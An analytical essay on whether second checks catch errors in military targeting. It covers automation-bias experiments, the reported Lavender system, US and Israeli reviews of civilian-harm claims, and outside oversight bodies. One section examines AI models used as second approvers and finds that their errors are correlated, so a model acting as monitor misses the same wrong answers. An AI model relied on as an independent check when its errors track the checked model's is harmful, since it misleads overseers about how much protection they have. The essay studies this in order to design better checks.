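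When software recommends a target and an officer approves it, the officer is already a second checker, so one way to ask whether a second approver catches mistakes is to ask whether officers catch the software's. People can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and both errors have killed people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because their automated tracking and identification systems failed and crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's computer had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

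*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier large experiment on the subject, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

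People who knew almost nothing about AI switched answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a little background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator more deferential. But the study did not measure how often people switched to a wrong answer, and its participants were members of the public in 2022 who had little reason to care about the aircraft.

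Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They estimated from a fitted model that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets switched their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), whether it was a human or a machine.

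This is the best evidence so far that military training helps, and it weighs against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a screen shows them. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers allowed for this difference in skill.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include rounds in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice and needed no change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers.

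The larger problem for targeting is that every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An officer using Maven normally sees a yellow box around a building first and then decides whether to agree, which is much more like the primed check in the hospital. The experiment's AI advice was also wrong about half the time. Research that Kahn and colleagues review found that people make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate machine, because they stop expecting errors. For both reasons, the cadets' 8 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high for officers in a real campaign. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a danger that the machine doesn't flag.

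### Twenty seconds for Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system Israel has used in war to classify people as suspected militants. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The sources said that the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

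They also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. At its peak the system had reportedly marked 37,000 people. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were not militants by the army's definition.

Checking the person's sex would catch some errors. Hamas's armed wing consists of men, so a woman's voice on the phone would show that the system had the wrong person. This 20-second check is independent of the software, since the officer listens to a recording or looks at a record. But it could not catch the error if the system had flagged a man because he had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

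The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim that reviews took only seconds. Citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, they say in a footnote that the early reporting was probably incorrect and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the most important decision was where to set the threshold. A second officer reviewing targets one at a time would never have examined that decision, so someone would have had to review the threshold itself.

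These accounts partly conflict, and outsiders can't resolve the conflict without records of how long each approval took and what material the officer opened. The six officers were describing their own work and had little to gain, but they were a small group who chose to speak to a critical magazine, so their experience may not have been typical.

### A second AI as the checker

Software could also do the second check. Fatigue and concerns about promotion wouldn't affect it, and it could compare every target with fresh imagery faster than any human team could. But a model used as the second approver may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

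*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In another dataset of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

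Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they made were more likely to be shared by other accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. One pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A military that bought those two models might have wrongly assumed that their judgements were independent.

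Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers, a role close to that of a second AI approver. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

More recent work has found similar results, though the size of the effect varies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. The study also used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's internal activity, in case this separated true claims from false ones better than the model's answers did. With probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were still at least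 as correlated as those of the written answers, at 0.28.

If the correlation between two models' errors were 0.25, a second AI would be well worth having. If each model missed 10 per cent of wrong targets, the pair would miss 3.25 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations that high would make a second model nearly pointless, but forecasting exaggerates the problem. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have never influenced one another. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

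All these experiments used text, and none involved targets, so they don't show how strongly errors would correlate between two systems that look for launchers in satellite images. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation directly, because counting companies or model families can overstate how different the models are. A military could do this with little effort by running both systems on a few thousand images with known contents and counting the buildings that both mislabel.

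Even two quite different models would make the same mistake if both relied on an outdated target database like the one behind the Minab strike, so a military would also need to give them different inputs.

### Designing a check that could fail a target

On this evidence, how a force sets up the second check matters more than whether it has one. Suppose an analyst nominates a building as a barracks. A second officer receives the coordinates and last week's imagery, but not the label or the software's score, and writes down what the building appears to be. The officer sees the nomination only after doing this. If the two answers differ, the target comes off that day's list until someone explains the difference, and the commander who wants the strike can't be the one to settle the question.

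This would take longer than agreeing with a colleague, and a force could not do it for every fleeting target. The force could reserve the procedure for buildings, old entries and places with civilians nearby, and give the work to experienced people. Officers should also be able to ask for a second opinion on any other target, because the nurses' voluntary checks did better than the compulsory ones.

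The check would still decay unless someone tested it. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, so that screeners who rarely see a real gun have something to find. A headquarters could add a few false targets to the queue, with a safeguard that removed them before anyone could act on them, and measure its own miss rate by counting how many the second approver approved.

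### A trial for targeting

A military could settle much of the argument with a randomised trial in an exercise. It would take old target folders whose true contents are now known and alter some of them, so that a clinic appears as a barracks or a unit that has moved out still appears to be there. Serving officers would then review the folders under several arrangements:

- one officer alone
- a second officer who sees the first one's decision
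- a second officer who uses the same folder but does not see the decision
- a second officer who does not see the decision and has newer imagery
- a second AI model in place of the second officer

The researchers would count the wrong targets approved and the valid ones rejected under each arrangement, and measure how long each took. They should run the test at four minutes a target, about the pace one officer would have needed to review every target in the later weeks in Iran, and again with much more time per target.

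The trial would be large but not impossible. Suppose one officer misses 10 per cent of wrong targets, and a second check with a correlation of 0.5 would cut that to 5.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, researchers would need about 550 altered folders in each arrangement. A fully independent check would cut the rate to 1 per cent, and detecting that would take only about 100. Researchers could alter only a small share of the folders without putting officers on their guard. If they altered one in 20, they would need 11,000 folders to include 550 altered ones. At four minutes each, that is about 730 hours, or a working week for 18 officers. Arrangements with two officers would need twice as many people, and the trial would have to be somewhat larger still because one careless officer can affect hundreds of results.

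An exercise can't reproduce the fear and fatigue of war, so its miss rates would probably be too low. The differences between arrangements should be more reliable. If second officers with fresh imagery caught hardly any more of the altered folders than one officer working alone, a force would do better to drop the second approver and give the first officer more time.

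## Can a military review its own strikes?

A second officer can catch a wrong target only before the strike. Afterwards, the military depends on its reviewers to find the mistake. There is better evidence about these reviews than about second approvers, because the US military has written thousands of reports on whether its strikes killed civilians, and outsiders have obtained enough of them to check how well the reviews were done.

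### Two sets of records

American reviews have two main stages. When someone alleges civilian harm, staff first make a short assessment of whether the claim is "credible", meaning more likely than not to be true. A commander can then order a full investigation.

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by researchers from Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, examined full investigations using 228 reports and interviews with current and former officers. The researchers summarised the results in Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*. Some investigators who could not travel asked witnesses to meet them elsewhere or had local people collect photographs. Those who did neither rarely explained why, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

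The journalist Azmat Khan examined the first stage in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). She analysed 1,311 assessments that the *New York Times* had obtained through information requests and lawsuits. The military had produced at least 2,866 in the period they covered, so the released ones may not be typical.

| | Columbia and CIVIC | *New York Times* |
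|---|---|---|
| Type of review | Full investigations | Mostly initial assessments |
| Where and when | Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2002–2015 | Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 |
| Reports | 228 | 1,311 |
| Investigators visited the site | 16% (about 36) | 1 |
| Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses | 21.5% (about 49) | 2 |

Part of the gap between the columns has an innocent explanation. An initial assessment is supposed to be quick, and the United States had far more troops on the ground in Afghanistan than it later had in Syria.

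The only site visit in Khan's records followed a strike on the al-Jadida district of Mosul in March 2017. A bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives inside a building, which collapsed on more than 100 civilians. Twelve investigators spent several weeks on the case and learned that neither American nor Iraqi forces had known about the families sheltering in the basement, a fact the investigators could not have found in military records.

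Assessors upheld 216 of the 1,311 claims, about one in six. The low rate does not prove bias, because several air forces were bombing the same cities, many allegations were vague, and the Islamic State (ISIS) had reason to exaggerate. Comparing the military's conclusions with what people found on the ground is more revealing.

The *Times* visited the sites of 60 upheld claims and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Around 37 per cent of all the upheld claims had started with a ground investigation by journalists or aid groups, and in those cases the official death tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the other upheld cases, Khan found a civilian toll nearly double the official figure.

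The records also differed from the ground reporting on causes. The military attributed 4 per cent of its upheld cases to misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites the *Times* visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The visited sites were not a random sample, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

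Anyone testing targeting software needs to know which past targets were wrong. A developer who relied on the military's own conclusions about its strikes would count some of the worst mistakes as successes. The 90 per cent accuracy figure reported for Lavender also came from the army using it.

### Why assessors rejected claims

Many wrong rejections came from bad records and weak evidence. More than half of the rejected claims failed because assessors could not match them to a particular strike, and the strike logs were unreliable. Hathaway and Khan's *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) quotes one officer's warning that a log "shouldn't be used to identify strikes". In another case the military gave coordinates more than 100 kilometres from Raqqa for a strike that its own report placed 11 kilometres north of the city.

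When assessors found the right strike, they relied heavily on aerial video. Crews film the aftermath for battle damage assessment, and nobody is routinely assigned to look for dead civilians. The video can't show people under a collapsed roof. It may also last only seconds, and rescuers often stay away at first because they fear a second bomb.

On 6 January 2017 a strike on the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three children of a man named Rafi Al Iraqi. The military had planned the strike in advance against a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters. Its assessor saw no civilians in the 82 seconds of footage available and rejected the claim of civilian deaths. The assessor also cited the planners' pre-strike conclusion that no civilians were in the building, treating the belief that had led to the strike as evidence that the strike was sound. The Pentagon acknowledged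 the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the *Times*.

The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) describes an unpublished Pentagon study of strikes in Afghanistan. It reports that in 90 per cent of the cases analysed, the first assessment from the air missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. The figure covers cases where there were casualties to find, so it is not the error rate for all aerial assessments.

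An outsider with the same 82 seconds of video might also have rejected the Zerai claim. Poor evidence is therefore a separate problem from a reviewer's interest in the result, although both get worse when the unit that fired also holds the evidence. In 2017 an officer assessing a strike on a supposed bomb factory in Mosul could at first get only a few seconds of footage. The officer obtained the rest after several more requests, which a reviewer with a stake in the outcome could have chosen not to make. The additional footage showed the blast reaching civilians, and the officer wrote that without it there would have been "insufficient evidence" to uphold the claim.

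In many cases the unit that carried out a strike also reviewed it. Hathaway and Khan describe a special operations unit that wrote one paragraph in response to an allegation about a strike near Raqqa. The unit said it had looked at its strikes in the area and found no evidence of civilian casualties. The paragraph contained no details from the footage, and the unit apparently faced no consequences for leaving them out.

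Other parts of the military could interpret the same evidence much more accurately than the units that carried out the strikes. In November 2015 a strike crew in Ramadi saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building and attacked it. Analysts at the air operations centre in Qatar then replayed 17 minutes of grainy video on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was a person about the size of a child. In 2016 reviewers found that a supposed explosives factory bombed in Syria was probably a cotton gin, that the apparent secondary explosions were reflections, and that one of the people fleeing was a child. The task force that had bombed the gin continued to call it a legitimate target because ISIS controlled most of Syria's cotton.

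Even an upheld claim rarely led to a change. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the 216 upheld cases, and only about a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Many of the mistakes may not have deserved punishment, but that does not explain why most of the records included no lessons. CIVIC's *Statement for the Record* cites a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the Pentagon had fully carried out only a minority of the recommendations from its own 2018 study of civilian casualties.

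### Talon Anvil and Baghuz

The gaps in the records often involved Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell that operated in Syria from 2014 to 2019. Its members, sometimes fewer than 20, found targets and directed strikes around the clock. The *Times* investigation that exposed it, summarised in Stars and Stripes (2021), relied on four unnamed officials who had worked with the cell on hundreds of strikes.

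The officials said the cell avoided the slower procedures for planned strikes by claiming self-defence, even for targets far from any fighting. Two sources said its members would turn drone cameras away at key moments so that investigators would have no video. If so, the people who chose and struck the target also decided what a reviewer could later see.

Pilots refused to drop bombs on doubtful targets, senior CIA officials complained, and Air Force analysts argued with the cell over whether figures on the screen were fighters or children. The sources said commanders ignored the reports. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, said the casualty rate was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of carelessness. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, attributed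 the deaths to "the misfortunes of war".

The best-known strike involving the cell was near the town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019, during the last battle for ISIS territory in Syria. According to the original *Times* report, republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, a drone was filming a crowd of women and children beside a riverbank when an American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on them. Two 2,000-pound bombs followed as survivors tried to flee. An analyst typed "Who dropped that?" in the air operations centre in Qatar, where staff were watching the video.

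An initial damage assessment estimated that about 70 people had died, and a legal officer flagged the strike as a possible war crime. But Hathaway and Khan write that the ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed its casualties. The *Times* reported that coalition forces bulldozed the site and that top leaders were not told. Gene Tate, an evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office, said that the office's report stalled and that all mention of the strike was removed from it. He also said he was forced out after criticising the inaction.

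After the story appeared in November 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, who ran the Army's forces at home and was outside the command responsible for Syria. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), he concluded that the ground commander had broken no law and had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Garrett found that reports were late and that nobody had properly closed the case, but he saw no attempt to hide it. He rejected the idea of "an inherent conflict" in how the military investigates civilian casualties.

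Austin accepted the conclusion about the strike, but wrote in the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022) that he was disappointed that the original review had missed deadlines and accepted gaps in its information. A critic quoted by Common Dreams disputed even the description of the reporting as "delayed", saying the people involved believed there had been none.

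Garrett's count of the dead is hard to judge. In 2021 Central Command said the strikes had killed 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 people whose status it could not determine. Middle East Eye gives Garrett's figures as 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians. The total fell from about 80 to 56, while the number of fighters more than tripled. Garrett may have had good evidence for both changes, but his full report is classified.

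Garrett was much more independent than the unit that had assessed its own strike, and his team did more work. But like the German prosecutors in the Kunduz case, he was mainly judging whether the commander had acted reasonably on the information available. Preventing another strike like Baghuz depends more on finding out why the commander was told the area was clear.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

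On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid charity. A US drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

The Pentagon first defended the attack. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September, the *Times* published a video reconstruction that traced Ahmadi's day using security camera footage and interviews with colleagues, and showed him loading water containers into the car. A week later, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

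The military had its own evidence by then. Investigation records that the *Times* obtained after a lawsuit indicate that analysts had assessed within about three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. People inside the military could therefore recognise the mistake, but senior officials continued to defend the strike in public until reporters had shown who the driver was. Without that reporting, they might have admitted the mistake later or not at all.

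Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The crew had started the day looking for a white Toyota, so each of Ahmadi's stops looked suspicious. Said recommended that strike cells include a "red team" to challenge the main team's interpretation before it fires. In December Austin accepted a recommendation not to discipline anyone.

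Said was outside the chain of command that ordered the strike, and he produced a useful diagnosis. His review is good evidence that a military can examine its own mistakes, although it began only after outsiders had made the mistake impossible to deny.

### Israel's adviser and prosecutor

Israel has tried to make review more independent while keeping it inside the military. The military advocate general, the army's chief lawyer, decides whether to open a criminal investigation after a strike. The advocate general's staff also advise commanders on the law of targeting, so the office has a stake in that decision when an investigation might show that its advice was wrong.

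The Turkel Commission, a state inquiry led by the retired Supreme Court judge Jacob Turkel, examined the system in a report published in February 2013. It found that Israel's arrangements broadly complied with international law but recommended 18 changes. These included protecting the advocate general's independence, strengthening the separate chief military prosecutor and giving the civilian attorney general more oversight. The commission did not call for splitting the advocate general's job in two.

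The commission also objected to the army using operational debriefings to decide whether a crime might have occurred. In a debriefing, soldiers tell their own commanders what went wrong so that the unit can learn. That encourages candour but is a poor way to gather evidence against the same commanders. The commission wanted a separate team to establish the facts quickly. In 2014 the army set up a fact-finding assessment mechanism, staffed by officers from outside the chain of command involved in the incident. It reports to the advocate general, who decides what happens next.

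The Israeli military's review mechanism can work quickly. It reported within days after Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024, and the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. Israel was under unusual pressure to respond because the dead included citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States.

Most cases that outsiders have been able to follow take much longer to produce results. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, looked at 52 incidents from October 2023 to June 2025 that the Israeli military had investigated or said it would investigate. It found that 46 were still unresolved or had ended without a finding of fault. Some of the open cases were recent. The group also relied on English-language press reports, so its sample leaves out incidents that got little attention.

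In October 2025 the advocate general, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned after admitting she had approved leaking a video in a case against soldiers accused of abusing a Palestinian detainee. She said she wanted to counter false claims against the military's law enforcement. The defence minister, whose government had fiercely criticised the prosecution, then appointed Itay Offir to the post, which kept both its roles. The leak was a serious breach, but a prosecutor who needs to win public support for investigating soldiers is poorly placed to investigate their commanders.

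### What happened when auditors stopped working for the factory

These cases suggest, but don't prove, that reviewers find fewer problems when they judge their own side. Units that review themselves may also carry out strikes that are harder to investigate because they are more secret and in less accessible places. Separating the effect of the reviewer from the difficulty of the case would require assigning reviewers at random, which researchers have done for pollution but not for strikes.

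The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the contract. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement in a two-year experiment, published in 2013.

The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system and left the rest on the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned unannounced to some of these plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

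Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the difference came more from the system than from the auditors' character.

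Plants under the new system also polluted less. The average fall was modest, about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's legal powers were the same in both groups, but accurate reports made it riskier to pollute.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. An air force also differs from a dye factory in that a commander has less direct influence over a reviewing officer than a plant has over an auditor it pays, and counting bodies under rubble is harder than measuring smoke. Still, the result fits Tirole's theory of collusion and gives a reason to expect that honest review would make commanders more careful before a strike.

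### Why crash investigators left the transport department

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil air crashes in the United States. When it opened in 1967, it was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft. If the board had found that the FAA had approved a dangerous design, it would have embarrassed its own department.

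In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration left the repairs to a voluntary programme by the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It reasoned that an investigator sometimes has to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". In the DC-10 case, the board had identified the problem in 1972 but could not compel the FAA to act. It still lacks that power, although the transport secretary must reply to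 its recommendations in writing.

The board does not need its own experts on every aircraft, because it invites the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA to contribute specialists, who help gather facts under its direction. The board's own staff analyse the cause, and the board members make the final decision on it. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so that its work does not turn into a dispute over money.

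Flying has become much safer since 1974, but better engines, radar and training all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the board's independence. The armed services still investigate their own crashes, but they usually keep the safety investigation separate from the legal one. Witnesses in the safety investigation can be promised confidentiality, because people are less candid about a mistake when the person asking may punish them for it.

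### The military's reply

The Pentagon's strongest argument for reviewing its own strikes is that it has evidence nobody else has. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, says officials can draw on planning data and intelligence sources that outside groups can't see. A resident may know that a bomb killed a family but not that it was meant for the house next door. Outsiders also make mistakes, and the *Times* could not find the exact impact site and witnesses for 25 of the 60 upheld cases it tried to check.

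Limited access also makes it hard for a military to review its own strikes. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, told Khan that investigators might be unable to reach a blast site or interview people in hostile territory. General Votel, who led the command at the time, called its ability to investigate a strike "extraordinarily limited", according to EA WorldView. But the *Times* later reached many of the same places, and Hathaway and Khan say that assessors did not take up many offers from journalists and others to put them in touch with witnesses.

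Internal review can also produce unwelcome results. The Department of War concluded that three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. One strike, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80. Assessors reached these figures from intelligence, imagery and public sources, without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. They were still assessing 15 other incidents.

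Since December 2023, Pentagon rules have barred anyone directly involved in a strike from assessing it. This removes the worst arrangement in Khan's records. But the report attributes the lack of interviews in Yemen to "the involved unit" not conducting them, so it is unclear how far that unit took part in the assessment. A commander or delegate must also approve each assessment and can return it with further guidance. Central Command had similar control over the findings of the Minab inquiry, although an outside general conducted it.

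The military's expertise is a good reason to have it supply evidence and specialists, but a weaker reason to let the command that carried out the strike interpret the evidence. Crash investigators, for example, use a manufacturer's engineers without letting the manufacturer decide the cause.

### Separating bias from missing evidence

The Pentagon could begin to settle the question with records it already has. For every assessment since 2014, it could note whether the assessor came from the unit that struck, from elsewhere in the same command or from outside it, and then compare how often new evidence overturned each group's rejections. Garrett's view would look much stronger if rejections by the units that struck were overturned no more often than the others. The comparison would not be conclusive, because journalists are more likely to reopen some kinds of cases than others.

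An experiment could rule that out. Researchers would take files from strikes where ground investigators have since established what happened, remove anything that identified the unit, and give the same files to several hundred officers. They would tell a randomly chosen half that their own command had carried out the strikes, and the other half that a different command had. Each officer would decide whether each claim of civilian deaths was credible.

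If officers rejected more true claims when they thought their own command was responsible, a force would have reason to take decisions about claims away from that command. If they rejected just as many whichever command they thought was responsible, the force should first spend money on longer video, accurate strike logs and staff to phone witnesses.

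## Can an outside body know enough and stay independent?

If officers prove too lenient in judging their own command, a government may give the job to an outside body. The military will object that outsiders can't see the secret intelligence behind a strike and wouldn't understand it if they could. Outsiders who gain access and skill may also come to share the outlook of the people they check, which economists call regulatory capture. Governments have faced these problems in overseeing surveillance, air safety and nuclear power.

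### Judges who read secret applications

The US surveillance court, the model for the proposed court on targeted killings, consists of ordinary federal judges who serve on it for up to seven years. Under Britain's "double lock", a minister approves a spying warrant, and a judge must normally approve it too before it takes effect. The judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies.

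The latest figures come from a U.S. Department of Justice letter to Congress (2026) and IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The British total below is the sum of the refusals that IPCO lists by category.

| | US surveillance court, 2025 | UK double lock, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications considered | 257 | About 7,200 |
| Refused in full | 3 | 13 |
| Refused in part | 15 | Not listed |
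| Changed or queried | 82 changed | 93 queried |

Critics call the judges a rubber stamp because they refuse so few applications. The American judges refused in full about 1 per cent of applications, and the British judges about 0.2 per cent. The American court rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018).

IPCO reads the same figures differently, saying in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* that few refusals indicate careful preparation by the agencies and rigour by its judges. Agencies can also ask for a non-binding view before they submit an unusual application, so some bad proposals are probably dropped before they can be counted as refusals. James Boasberg, who served on the American court, told a conference that its judges ask how officials know that the target, and not his wife,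 will use a computer, Law360 reported.

The American figures support Boasberg only because officials count drafts. The government has to submit a draft application at least a week before it wants a decision, and often revises it after the judges ask questions. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with changes. But by the count of drafts, it changed or refused 100 of 257, or 39 per cent. The letter doesn't describe the changes, so some may have been small, but a court that simply approved what it received would not have changed or refused so many.

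A judge who reads an application carefully can still miss what officials left out. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the FBI's files, found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

IPCO can inspect files too, but an agency has still misled it. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told IPCO that it had neither confirmed nor denied to a BBC journalist that a man known as Agent X was its informant. But an officer had confirmed it, and the BBC had notes and a recording to prove it. IPCO's investigation, published in July 2026, found that MI5 had also given false evidence to two courts. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report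 into Agent X Investigation* (2026) that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight".

IPCO did better in a dispute over documents it already knew existed. In November 2023 its inspectors asked the Foreign Office for papers that officials had cited in applications. The foreign secretary, David Cameron, refused in July 2024, saying they fell outside IPCO's remit. It was the first time a public authority had refused IPCO a document. Leveson invoked his legal power to compel disclosure, and a new foreign secretary released the papers that September. Leveson has since insisted that IPCO alone decides which documents are relevant.

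IPCO has a panel of outside technical experts, who join some inspections and have helped it work out how to examine the agencies' use of AI. Its funding is a weak point because the home secretary, who approves many of the warrants, also sets its budget. The home secretary cut that budget by about 4 per cent for 2025–26 while demand was rising. A body that reviewed strikes would be safer if a legislature funded it directly.

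### The drone inquiry and the missing papers

The nine members of parliament on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee routinely read highly classified material. The committee looked into the drone strike that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of ISIS, in Syria on 21 August 2015. The strike was Britain's first use of a drone to kill a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign it had joined.

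The strike was part of a continuing intelligence operation, which put it outside the committee's normal remit. Cameron, then prime minister, allowed an inquiry but limited it to the threat Khan posed. The inquiry would rely on a briefing and the written assessments from the time. Cameron said he did not want to divert staff from a live operation.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament did receive important evidence. According to its report, *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), it saw two MI5 assessments and 25 of the intelligence reports behind them. It concluded from these that Khan had encouraged people in several countries to carry out attacks and had given some of them instructions for making bombs.

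But the government refused to hand over material on targeting procedures and possible civilian harm, or the papers that officials had put to ministers before the decision. It said both lay outside the agreed scope. The committee could therefore confirm that Khan was dangerous, but could not determine whether ministers had good grounds for thinking an attack was imminent. Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* argues that without the papers put to ministers, the committee could never have determined whether the ministers' judgement was rational. Counter Terror Business reported that the committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, said the assessment of possible collateral damage raised questions that needed further scrutiny.

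The government also controlled the timing. The committee finished its report in December 2016 and waited four months for the last requests to black out secret passages. Six days after they arrived, the new prime minister, Theresa May, announced an early election. The committee accepted every deletion because it had no time to argue before parliament dissolved. Defty (2019) points out in *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report* that two years later the government had still not replied in detail, despite a commitment to answer such reports within 60 days.

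The members had clearance and presumably enough skill to read the missing papers, but they lacked the power to demand them. In a review of AI-assisted strikes, lacking that power matters more than a shortage of engineers, because a government could show reviewers the evidence that a target was dangerous and withhold the software's recommendation.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives inside the factory blew up much of the surrounding district, and at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch public learned of their country's role only in 2019, from journalists. After parliament called for an independent inquiry, the defence minister set up a commission in 2020 under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister.

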